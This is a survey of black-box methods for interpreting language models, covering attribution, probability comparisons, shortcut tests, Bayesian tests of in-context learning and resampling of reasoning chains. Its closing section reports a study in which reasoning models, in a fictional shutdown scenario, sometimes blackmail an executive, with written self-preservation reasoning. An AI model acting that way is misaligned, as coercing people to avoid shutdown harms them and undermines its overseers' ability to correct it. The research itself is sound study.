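*Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) extends the approach to individual input tokens, using a method called distribution-based sensitivity analysis. For a 100-token prompt, sampling 20 answers to the original and 20 to each version with one token changed would require 2,020 answers. Testing every token at the usual 5% level would flag about five by chance even if none mattered, so the results need a correction for multiple tests. For a single next token, a researcher with the full output distribution can compute the distance directly, without sampling.

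### Finding interactions among many inputs

Scores for individual parts can't express how the parts work together. For two clues A and B, the interaction is

v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

In the museum example, the interaction is −1.10 when either clue is enough and +1.10 when the model needs both. A negative interaction means that the clues are redundant, and a positive one means that they are worth more together than separately. The interaction therefore distinguishes these two cases, which have the same Shapley values. Measuring every interaction is difficult at scale, since 100 inputs have 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples.

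Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, search for interactions among as many as 1,000 inputs. They assume that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few inputs. SPEX writes the model's output as a sum with one term for every possible set of inputs, using a Fourier transform:

f(m) = Σ (−1)^(m·k) F(k)

The mask m records which inputs are present, k is a set of inputs, m·k is the number of inputs in k that are present, and F(k) is the strength of that set's effect. For the two museum clues, F(k) is a quarter of the interaction above, so −0.27 or +0.27.

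SPEX chooses its masks so that the unknown strengths add up in groups. Most strengths are close to zero, so a group often contains only one large one. Shifting the masks flips the sign of that strength in a pattern that depends on which inputs belong to its set. SPEX then identifies the set from the pattern using an error-correcting code, which engineers use to recover messages from noisy channels, so it doesn't have to try every combination.

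On film reviews and two question-answering datasets, SPEX predicted the models' outputs when random parts of the input were masked up to about 20% better than methods that score each part separately. In an example with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction it found was between exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to study a mistake by GPT-4o mini, a closed model. They changed the trolley problem, an ethical dilemma, so that the runaway trolley was heading away from the five people on the track. When asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Using SPEX, they found that an interaction among both instances of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever" pushed the model towards the wrong answer. They suggest that the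 model may be overfitted to the original puzzle.

In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) noticed that important interactions usually come with important smaller ones. If three words matter as a group, pairs of them tend to matter too. Decision trees learn this structure well, so ProxySPEX fits an ensemble of trees to the model's outputs under random masks and extracts the interactions from the trees. It matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, and its predictions were about 15–25% better than those of a LASSO fit without interactions. The evidence is still limited. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that SPEX was tested on only a handful of datasets, and that human annotators marked a flat set of words, which can't confirm how SPEX combines them.

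The table gives the number of model runs for each method. The figures follow from the formulas and experimental settings in the papers, except for the number of random orders, 50, which is arbitrary.

| Method | Runs for n parts | n = 20 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | n + 1 | 21 | 101 |
| Exact Shapley values | 2^n | about 1 million | about 10^30 |
| Shapley values from 50 random orders | about 50n | 1,000 | 5,000 |
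| ContextCite | grows with k · log n | 32–256 | 32–256 |
| MExGen's version of LIME, at one level | 5n to 10n | 100–200 | 500–1,000 |
| SPEX | grows with log n | about 13,000 | about 20,000 |
| ProxySPEX | 2 to 8 times n · log₂ n | 170–690 | 1,300–5,300 |

Running the deletions on a smaller model saves computation, but *AttriBoT* (2024) reports that smaller substitutes reproduce the target model's scores less faithfully. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) gives another reason to be cautious about substitutes. It compared how 11 models responded to changes in their system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Some changes made the models' predictions agree more, but the shifts in those predictions were still almost unrelated across models, with an average r² below 0.1. With access to a model's internals, the method in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw,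 Mehta and colleagues, 2026) can estimate all leave-one-out scores in a number of runs that doesn't grow with n. Its guarantee requires derivatives of the output and an assumption about how smoothly the model responds as parts of the input are faded out.

### Comparisons with gradients and attention

Gradients and attention weights can give attribution scores from a single run, but they require access to the model's internals. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, compared them with ContextCite-style fits on Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B. Averaging the attention weights gave poor results on Phi-3.5-mini. They then trained a method called AT2 to weight each attention head (one of the parallel attention units in a layer) by how well it predicted the effects of deletions. AT2 consistently beat gradients and average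 attention, and did about as well as fits to many deletions. Training it took roughly 64,000 model runs, but scoring a new answer then took less than half the time of one run.

These tests favour methods based on deletions, because they define a good score as one that predicts what happens after a deletion. *Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) instead compared scores with the passages that human annotators had marked as evidence for 3,279 questions. It tested language models that return probabilities for a fixed set of answers. Like AT2, the paper's method learns from attention, with leave-one-out scores as its training targets. On 20 of 24 models, it nevertheless ranked a marked passage first more often than leave-one-out did. For the models based on Gemma, it was 33–36 times as fast as leave-one-out and 68–88 times as fast as ContextCite with 128 runs.

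The two methods were roughly tied on questions where deleting one passage could change the prediction substantially. Leave-one-out fell behind when the evidence appeared twice or the model could answer without the document. Its scores may still have been right about the model, because annotators mark what justifies the correct answer, and a model may have relied on something else or on nothing in the document.

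### Inputs unlike the training data

As with shortened contexts, a change in the output may come from the oddness of the altered input rather than the missing information. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, "He sometimes visits San Francisco" follows sentences about John and then Charlie. Deleting the sentence about Charlie removes one fact and changes another, because "he" now refers to John. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that unnatural text can make a model refuse to answer.

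Researchers have tried several ways to make the altered inputs less strange. Deleting whole sentences usually leaves grammatical text, and MExGen's version of LIME changes only a few units at a time to stay close to the original. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) replaces the removed text with end-of-sequence tokens. A more natural option is to have a second language model write a plausible replacement, as ReAGent does (reviewed in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan, 2026). But the replacement adds new information, so the score depends partly on what the second model wrote.

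*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a stricter standard, that attribution scores should predict the effects of changes to the input and that the model should have been trained on inputs with the same kinds of changes. According to the paper, gradients fail the first condition and perturbation methods usually fail the second. Training a model on masked text would help, but someone studying an off-the-shelf model can't do that.

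Faithfulness tests check whether attribution scores match the model's behaviour. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two common ones. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the prediction after removing the highest-scoring parts, and sufficiency is the drop when only those parts remain. Both tests also alter the input, so they have the same problem as the methods they evaluate. A method could do well by finding the words whose removal disrupts the model most.

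Softer tests blank out each token at random, with a probability that depends on its score, so that fewer inputs lose all their unimportant or all their important words. Huang and Chan found that these tests can favor methods that give higher scores on average, because those methods keep more of the text. They correct this by raising all of a method's scores to a power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, taking square roots turns scores of 0.81 and 0.09 into 0.9 and 0.3, which raises their average from 0.45 to 0.6. After this correction, a method combining gradients with attention did well on comprehensiveness for Llama and Mistral models, but no method dominated on sufficiency.

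What a model learned in training can also make the effects of removing text hard to interpret. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) found that removing the sentences each method selected had a limited effect, because models can write plausible text from what they learned in training. A low score may therefore mean that the model didn't use a sentence, or that it used the sentence but didn't need it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tested four methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, and found that none could reliably distinguish use of the context from use of prior knowledge.

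Better replacements and fairer tests still wouldn't show how a model used its input. All the tests compare predicted outputs with actual ones, so two models that respond identically to every deletion would get identical results, even if their layers worked differently. In the trolley example, GPT-4o mini may have recognised the famous puzzle and recalled its usual answer, or it may have reasoned about the new scenario and lost track of the word "away". The interaction that SPEX found is compatible with both. Butler and colleagues say ProxySPEX answers the question "what combinations of inputs matter?", and they leave how the model computes its answer from those inputs to researchers who study its internals.

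## Testing which rule a model follows by comparing probabilities

Deleting and replacing text shows which parts of an input matter. To test more directly whether a model follows a particular rule, a researcher can choose inputs for which that rule and a rival rule imply different outputs.

English verb agreement is a simple case. Hu and Levy (2023) use the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. The verb should be "are" because the subject is "keys". A model could get this right by identifying the subject, but it could also follow a cruder rule.

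| Beginning of the sentence | Match the subject | Match the nearest noun | Match the first noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet" | are | is | are |
| "Near the keys, the cabinet" | is | is | are |

If the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is" in the first row, it isn't matching the nearest noun. The second row tests the first-noun rule in the same way. But a model that gets both rows right may still not be identifying the subject. It could be ignoring every noun that follows a preposition and matching the last remaining noun, which also produces "are" and then "is". Another sentence, such as "The keys that the guard carries", would test that rule, because the rule wrongly produces "is" there.

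In any test of this kind, a failed prediction refutes the proposed rule, provided that the inputs isolate it. But a successful prediction does not exclude other rules that predict the same outputs, including rules that nobody has thought of. As Barez and colleagues point out, it also does not exclude very different internal computations that produce those outputs. A model may also follow a rule in most sentences and break it in others, so researchers test many examples and report percentages.

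### Minimal pairs and surprisal

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one feature, usually so that only one is grammatical. The researcher adds up the log-probabilities of each sentence's tokens and counts the model as correct if the grammatical sentence has the higher total.

Many papers report surprisal instead, which is the negative log-probability of a word given the words before it:

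surprisal(word) = −log p(word | preceding words)

An unlikely word has a high surprisal. For a single token, surprisal equals the model's loss. The figures below are invented and use natural logarithms.

| Part of the sentence | "… are old" | "… is old" |
|---|---|---|
| "The keys to the cabinet" | 28.00 | 28.00 |
| the verb | 1.61 | 3.22 |
| "old" | 4.61 | 4.42 |
| Total surprisal | 34.22 | 35.64 |

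The grammatical sentence has a total surprisal 1.42 nats lower, so the model assigns it about four times the probability of the ungrammatical one. The sentences begin the same way, so the difference comes only from the verb and the word after it. "Are" alone is five times as likely as "is", and the word after it slightly narrows the gap.

Why compare pairs at all, instead of treating any sentence with a low probability as ungrammatical? A language model gives every string some probability, and plenty of grammatical sentences are very unlikely. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain this by splitting a sentence's probability into two parts, the probability that someone wants to express its message and the probability that they express it with or without an error. Roughly:

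P(grammatical sentence) ≈ P(message) · P(no error)

P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ P(message) · P(this error)

If two sentences express the same message, dividing one sentence's probability by the other's cancels the probability of the message and leaves only the effect of the error. If the messages differ, the difference in their probabilities can distort the comparison. GPT-2 gave the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", probably because people seldom write about several moons. A model might also give "He went to the store herself" a higher probability than "Cordelia went to the store herself" because "he" is a much more common subject than "Cordelia", which wouldn't show that the model lacks the rule for "herself".

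Hu and colleagues tested their account on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The log-probabilities of the two sentences in a pair were strongly correlated, as they should be if both depend on the same message, and the correlation weakened as the sentences diverged in meaning. On the English pairs, GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B assigned the grammatical sentence the higher probability about 80% of the time. Probability was a poorer guide without the pairing, as a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scored higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, even after corrections for sentence length and word frequency.

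Critics regard this overlap as a failing of the models, since people can judge a sentence without seeing a second version of it. Hu and colleagues reply that their account predicts it. This seems right as a defence of minimal pairs, but it doesn't settle whether a model represents grammaticality as distinct from likelihood. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) notes that the contrast within a pair could reflect either, and *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) looks for the distinction in activations instead.

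### Asking the model for a judgement

Most people would find it easier to ask a chatbot which sentence is correct than to read its probabilities. Hu and Levy compared the two methods. In the direct version, they fed a model the start of a sentence and read the probability of the next word. In the prompted version, they put the same words inside a question such as "What word is most likely to come next?" and read the probability of the word as an answer. A model that performed the prompted task perfectly would give the same probabilities in both versions.

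"Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models" compares reading a model's probabilities directly with asking it questions in a prompt. The tests covered three sizes of Flan-T5 and three OpenAI models from the GPT-3 era on four tasks: predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two endings (an archer releasing an "arrow" or an "interview"), judging single sentences, and comparing two sentences. Reading the probabilities directly nearly always gave the best results. The two methods agreed less as the questions moved further from plain next-word prediction.

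A model needs to know more than grammar to answer a question about grammar. Hu and colleagues give the example of a model that never saw the word "grammatical" in training. It could have learned every rule of English and still be unable to answer a question that uses the word. Hu and Levy therefore conclude that a wrong answer to a prompt does not prove that a model lacks a rule.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) repeated the comparison with 21 open models of 1.5 to 405 billion parameters. Direct measurement was still more accurate than prompting for models below 70 billion parameters, but prompting was more accurate from 70 billion upwards, perhaps because larger models interpret the questions better.

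The two methods still disagreed about which sentence pairs a model got right. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was about 0.25, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Song and colleagues also found that a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than those of a nearly identical model, such as one trained from a different random starting point. A large model can answer questions about grammar accurately without reporting the probabilities it uses when it writes.

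For some questions, measuring probabilities directly is less accurate than prompting or can't work at all. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested scalar inferences, such as taking "some" to mean "not all", and found that direct probabilities gave lower accuracy than prompts for nearly all models. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) tested whether models take an ambiguous "he" to mean John or Bill. The word is the same in both readings, so its probability can't distinguish them.

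Both methods also depend on scoring details. Models often favour an answer because of its position in a list, so *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) presents every pair in both orders and reports how often the answer stays the same. It also cites evidence that normalising probabilities, for instance by sentence length, can change which sentence counts as better.

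A model's direct probabilities are more relevant than its prompted answers for testing which rule it follows when it writes. The prompted answers are better evidence of how it will judge text that a user shows it.

### Inputs on which a shortcut fails

A model can do well on a test by following a rule that happens to work on most of the test's examples. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen investigated this in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could reach this answer by working out who paid whom, or by assuming that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words.

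MNLI, a large training set for the task, contains 2,158 examples that support the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it, so training on it does little to discourage the shortcut. McCoy and colleagues therefore built HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs that tests this shortcut and two narrower ones. Each shortcut gives the right answer on half of the examples that test it.

| Shortcut: a sentence implies … | First sentence | Second sentence, which does not follow |
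|---|---|---|
| anything made from its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| any complete clause or phrase in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The researchers trained four models on MNLI, including BERT, an early transformer. Each model gave a probability for each possible label, and the label with the highest probability counted as its answer. All four did well on MNLI's own test and nearly perfectly on the half of HANS where the shortcuts work. On the other half, accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have given 50%.

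The results show that these models had not learned the correct rule. McCoy and colleagues describe the behaviour only as "consistent with" the shortcuts, and BERT did not always follow the shortcuts. It scored 0% when the second sentence swapped the subject and object, but 39% on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor". A model that used only word overlap would have scored 0% on both.

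Later studies still use HANS. *UNMASK* (2026), which looks for shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that BERT with ordinary training scores 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% where the three shortcuts fail. BERT's overall score of 52.4% would, on its own, suggest that the model is guessing. The scores where the shortcuts fail can also mislead on their own. LEACE, one of the remedies tested, raised them to between 34% and 50%, but accuracy on sentences that do follow fell to 72%, so part of the apparent improvement may come from answering "does not follow" more often.

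Newer generative models don't necessarily do better. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026), the small chat model Gemma 3 1B scores 52.3% on HANS overall. A model that nearly always uses the shortcuts would get about that score, and so would one that guesses. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports that its training method improved LLaMA and Qwen models mainly on the examples where the shortcuts fail, which reveals more about the rule than an overall score does.

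HANS has been public since 2019, so recent models may have seen it in training, which makes a high score weaker evidence than it was. New examples of the same kind avoid this problem. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) builds such examples to compare how much text-only and visually grounded models rely on similarity between sentences.

### Matching predictions to n-gram rules

McCoy and colleagues began with three suspected shortcuts. Nguyen (2024), in *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics*, searched hundreds of simple rules for the one closest to each of the model's predictions.

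An n-gram is a run of n tokens. To predict what follows "the tired dog", the simplest rule finds every occurrence of those three tokens in the training data and counts which tokens come next. Another rule drops "tired" and looks up "the dog". A third replaces "tired" with a wildcard, so that "the brown dog" and "the old dog" also count. If "the [any token] dog" occurs 200 times and "slept" follows it 30 times, this rule gives "slept" a probability of 0.15. Nguyen's largest set of rules covers the ways to keep, drop or replace tokens in a context of up to seven tokens.

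He measured how far a rule's prediction q was from the model's prediction p with the variational distance:

d(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

The total variation distance between two distributions is the share of probability that would have to move between tokens to turn one into the other. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no tokens in common. For the two predictions about leaving the foggy airport, it is 0.5.

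At each position, Nguyen picked the rule whose probabilities were closest to the model's and checked whether the rule and the model had the same most likely token. He did this for one model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4, and another trained on Wikipedia.

| | TinyStories | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 160 million parameters | 1.4 billion parameters |
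| Test text | 100 new stories, about 22,000 tokens | ten new passages of 2,048 tokens |
| Agreement with the closest rule for each token | 78% | 65% |
| Agreement with a single fixed rule | 57% | 44% |

The paper's headline figures, 79% and 68%, are slightly higher because they come from selecting rules by the largest difference on any single token. On TinyStories, agreement was nearly the same for models with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters.

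These percentages are easy to overinterpret, since Nguyen selected each rule after seeing the model's prediction. With enough rules, one of them will match almost any prediction. For example, if the set had one rule for each token in the vocabulary, predicting that token with certainty, one of the rules would always agree with the model's top token. Nguyen therefore also reports the average distance between the model's prediction and the closest rule. On TinyStories it falls from 0.74 with one token of context to 0.27 with seven, so rules that use more context do describe the predictions better, though 0.27 is still a considerable distance.

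The fixed rule always uses the longest stretch of recent context, up to seven tokens, that occurs in the training data. Its predictions therefore don't depend on the model's, which makes it a fairer test of the hypothesis that the model simply looks up the longest match. On TinyStories, the rule's top token differs from the model's 43% of the time. This refutes that hypothesis, but not the looser claim that most predictions resemble some n-gram rule. Nguyen calls his rules descriptions rather than explanations, because explaining a prediction would require identifying in advance which rule applies.

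He also trained five models on the same data in different orders and found that the predictions they agreed on tended to be close to those of an n-gram rule, even when the context was rare in the training data. During training, the model's predictions first moved closer to those of short rules and later away from them, while they kept moving closer to those of rules that use six or seven tokens. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) describes earlier evidence of a similar shift in GPT-2, whose predictions came to correlate with longer n-grams as training went on.

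Although the method treats the model as a black box, it requires counts from the model's training data. Nguyen could get these counts because he trained the models himself, but an outsider could not get them for most commercial models.

### Is learning from examples Bayesian?

In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Several researchers have proposed that it approximates Bayesian inference, which starts with prior beliefs and revises them by the rules of probability as observations arrive. These beliefs aren't visible in the output, but the hypothesis restricts how the output probabilities can change as examples are added.

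Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, test a restriction called the martingale property. It applies to data whose order doesn't matter, such as repeated flips of one coin. After n observations, the model should give every future observation the same distribution, however far ahead it is:

p(Z(n+1) = z | z(1), …, z(n)) = p(Z(n+k) = z | z(1), …, z(n))

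To predict an observation several steps ahead, the model generates the observations in between, then averages over the possibilities. These generated values contain no new information about the coin, so on average they shouldn't change the prediction.

If a Bayesian reasoner initially considers every bias equally likely and then sees seven heads in ten flips, the probability of heads on the next flip is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 2/3. If the reasoner only imagines that next flip, the probability of heads on the one after it becomes 9/13 after imagined heads and 8/13 after imagined tails. The weighted average is (2/3 · 9/13) + (1/3 · 8/13), which is again 2/3. A model that also started at 2/3 but moved to 0.8 after imagined heads and 0.6 after imagined tails would average 0.73, so it would have become more confident in heads without seeing another flip.

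Falck and colleagues gave models a series of observations, had them generate many continuations and calculated two statistics. One measures whether the average value drifts as the continuation gets longer. The other measures whether the change between an earlier and a later value depends on the value just before them. If a model is Bayesian, both should be zero apart from chance variation, so the researchers compared them with the range produced by a real Bayesian model. The test requires only generated values, so it also works on models that don't return probabilities.

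The tests covered Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. After 50 coin flips, most models stayed within the Bayesian range for continuations of 25 flips, with GPT-4 the main exception. With 100 flips, violations were more frequent. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models shown except GPT-3.5 clearly violated the property. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 deviated on short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diagnoses.

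A third test measured how quickly a model's uncertainty shrinks as it sees more coin flips. The uncertainty of Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 shrank more slowly than the Bayesian rate, while Mistral-7B and the larger GPT-3 were closer to it.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. Long continuations are weaker evidence for this than short ones, because small errors accumulate. If a model had a 1% chance of making an error at each step, it would make at least one in 22% of 25-step continuations and 63% of 100-step ones. The researchers allowed for this by keeping the continuations fairly short and removing outliers. Their data were deliberately simple, and the models are now very old, so the result doesn't show how current models behave.

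Passing the test would not have established the hypothesis either, because a model that gave heads a probability of 0.5 after any sequence of flips would satisfy the martingale property without learning anything from the examples.

*Position* (2025) applied the same idea to prior-fitted networks, which are trained specifically to make Bayesian predictions. On average, the networks' predictions narrowed slightly during the first few imagined observations, which violates the property, and then stabilised. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) explains that if a model's predictions have the property, a researcher can use its continuations to estimate how much of its uncertainty comes from having seen too little data.

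*Martingale Score* (2025) extends the test to models that reason before they answer. It measures whether a model's initial confidence in a claim predicts the direction in which that confidence changes during reasoning. A Bayesian reasoner's initial confidence would not predict this. A model fails the test if it usually becomes more confident in whatever it already believed, which the paper treats as a sign of entrenchment. Passing does not show that a model is Bayesian, because a model that changed its mind at random could also pass.

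## Following a model's expected answer through a generated text

Many models write out step-by-step reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. By the time such a model reaches its answer, the preceding text has usually determined what the answer will be, so the output probabilities at that point reveal little about how uncertain the model was earlier. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, 2024) describes a GPT-3.5 response in which the model's estimated confidence was about 40% at the first token and about 100% at the last.

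To follow the change in between, researchers estimate an answer distribution at each point in the response:

P(final answer = a | question, first t tokens of the response)

A model's answer distribution describes final answers that may be thousands of tokens away, while its output distribution covers only the next token. The model never computes the answer distribution directly, so researchers have to estimate it from outside the model.

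### Forcing an answer or letting the model continue

Forced answering, also called early answering, means stopping the model partway, adding a cue such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and reading the probabilities of the possible answers. Resampling means letting the model continue from the same point many times and counting the answers it reaches. *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough* (2026) measures both as the share of N continuations that end in a given answer, with the cue for forced answering and without it for resampling. Both methods require a prefill, which means giving the model a partly written response to continue.

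The two can give very different numbers. Suppose a model has to work out when a train arrives if it leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes. The probabilities of the correct answer, 11:05, are invented.

| Response so far | Forced answer | Resampling |
|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| "85 minutes is 1 hour and 25 minutes." | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| "One hour after 9:40 is 10:40." | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| "Another 25 minutes makes it 11:05." | 1.00 | 1.00 |

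The forced answers improve as the arithmetic appears in the text. The resampled answers are mostly right from the start, because the model usually goes on to do the arithmetic.

If the true probability of an answer is p, an estimate from resampling N times has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). With 100 samples and a true value of 0.5, this is 0.05, and halving it takes 400 samples. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.07, so a rise from 0.50 to 0.60 between neighbouring sentences could easily be chance. A forced answer that is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, has no sampling error if the researcher can read its probability directly.

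Forced answering is the older technique for studying written reasoning. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, used it on a chat model with 175 billion parameters to test whether its reasoning was post-hoc, meaning written after the conclusion was already inevitable. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question in eight multiple-choice tasks, cut each chain off after every sentence, and asked the model for its answer each time. On three sets of science questions (ARC Easy, ARC Challenge and OpenBookQA), the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it did so more than 60% of the time.

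Reasoning that changes the answer doesn't necessarily improve it. On the logic test LogiQA, a chain of thought raised accuracy by only about one percentage point, yet AQuA was the only task where answers depended more on the reasoning. The model tested is now very old, and its chains of thought averaged only four sentences.

Some later work measures the drop in log-probability instead of counting changed answers. *LIFT* (2025) gives the formula for the effect of removing step i and everything after it:

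log p(a | question, all steps) − log p(a | question, steps 1 to i − 1)

In the train example, removing the last two sentences lowers the log-probability of "11:05" by log(1.00/0.55), or 0.60. This drop is the combined effect of the two sentences and doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Tokens at which the answer changes

Bigelow and colleagues used resampling to look for forking tokens, where choosing a plausible alternative leads to a very different answer. They had GPT-3.5 write a response by always picking the most likely token. At each position they took up to ten alternatives with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations after each, and weighted the answers by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them. This took about a million tokens per response, which cost $2 at the time.

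In one response, the model had to identify an actress born on 19 June 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one until token 34, when the model began writing "Mia Sara" and, not very surprisingly, almost all the probability moved to her. The result was stranger for a mathematics problem, where the correct answer, 21, was the most likely at the start. After an opening parenthesis, the most likely answer was $3,528, but with another token in place of the parenthesis, it was $504.

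To find such shifts automatically, the researchers fitted a statistical model that divides each curve into segments and tests whether at least one abrupt break is much more plausible than none. They found a break in 63% of responses to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names and 43% of those to MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects. The share was 27–32% for each of two sets of mathematics problems and a set of questions that require combining facts, 7% for short stories, and zero for a simple coin-flip puzzle. Most responses without a break held the same answer with high confidence throughout.

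A break in the curve shows only what happened along the path the model took. The researchers therefore also estimated how likely the model was to get through a whole response without picking a token that would have changed the answer distribution greatly. If h(t) is the total probability of such tokens at position t, the chance of avoiding them all is

S = (1 − h(1)) · (1 − h(2)) · … · (1 − h(T))

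(The paper's printed formula is one minus the product of the h values, which would rise over a response, but its curves fall.) Even a 4% risk at each of 40 positions leaves only about a 20% chance of avoiding them all. The averages for the seven tasks ranged from 13% to 33%, even though the threshold was high, roughly a shift from 50–50 between two answers to 93–7. A single sampled response is therefore a poor guide to what the model would usually answer.

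With thirty samples, the standard error can be as high as 0.09, so some of the smaller fluctuations in these curves are noise. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) collected up to 1,000 samples per alternative token from Llama-3-8B. Most of the fluctuations disappeared, leaving smooth curves with a few sharp breaks. The noise fell almost exactly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of samples, as expected from sampling error.

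They used this pattern to reduce the number of samples needed by pooling the counts from neighbouring positions, except across a detected break. With 30 samples at every fourth token, pooling was as good as having 3.3 times as many samples. At the largest breaks, however, the raw counts were slightly more accurate than the pooled ones. Sampling only every 16 tokens largely missed the breaks. The tests covered multiple-choice questions and two models with 8 billion parameters, so longer reasoning and larger models may behave differently.

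### Why resampling a sentence differs from deleting it

When reasoning runs to thousands of tokens, sentences are a more practical unit to study than single tokens. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a model trained to reproduce the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect response to each. The responses averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. At each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations.

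Deleting a sentence from a finished chain of thought may change nothing, because the later sentences stay in place and often repeat or build on it. Leave-one-out has the same problem when clues are duplicated. Resampling discards that sentence and everything after it and has the model write them again, so a different sentence can affect the rest of the response.

| Intervention on sentence i | What happens to the later sentences | What the result measures |
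|---|---|---|
| Delete it | They stay as written | Whether the answer needs it, given the rest of the text |
| Cut the text before it and force an answer | They disappear | Whether the answer needs any of the reasoning from there on |
| Resample from it | The model writes new ones | Whether a different continuation leads to different answers |

Resampling often produces nearly the same sentence again, in which case it reveals little about the original one's importance. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only the continuations in which the new sentence has a different meaning, as judged by comparing embeddings. Their counterfactual importance is

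KL(answers after a different sentence ‖ answers after the original sentence)

If only ten of 100 continuations begin with a different sentence, the standard error for a probability of 0.5 rises to 0.16. According to the paper, the measure becomes unreliable in such cases.

Calculations changed the forced answers most, but when sentences were resampled, those that made a plan or expressed doubt had the highest counterfactual importance. A plan can make a calculation almost certain to follow without containing its result.

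One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits at four bits each make 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary, and its initial zero doesn't count. In sentence 13 the model proposed converting the number to decimal, which eventually led to the correct answer of 19. Resampling showed a sharp rise in accuracy at this sentence. Forced answers did not show this rise, because the model had only decided to do the calculation and would still have answered incorrectly if stopped there.

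### When the content comes back

When a researcher removes a sentence and resamples the rest of the response, the model may return to the same idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore resample until the sentence's content no longer appears in the rest of the reasoning. They call the number of attempts this takes the sentence's resilience, and they compare the answers with and without the content.

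Macar and colleagues applied this to a fictional scenario in which a company plans to shut down an AI system that has access to compromising emails about an executive. Four reasoning models sometimes responded with blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation, such as the claim that survival takes precedence over ethics, disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them hardly changed how often the models blackmailed the executive. Sentences planning the blackmail had a larger effect. They caution that this doesn't rule out self-preservation as a motive, since the measure is black-box and the written reasons may not match the model's internal representations.

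In the same scenario, inserting handwritten sentences to discourage blackmail had little effect on average. Sentences with similar meanings that the model generated at the same point had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated blackmail. This matters for any test that edits reasoning, because a model may ignore or correct text it would not have written.

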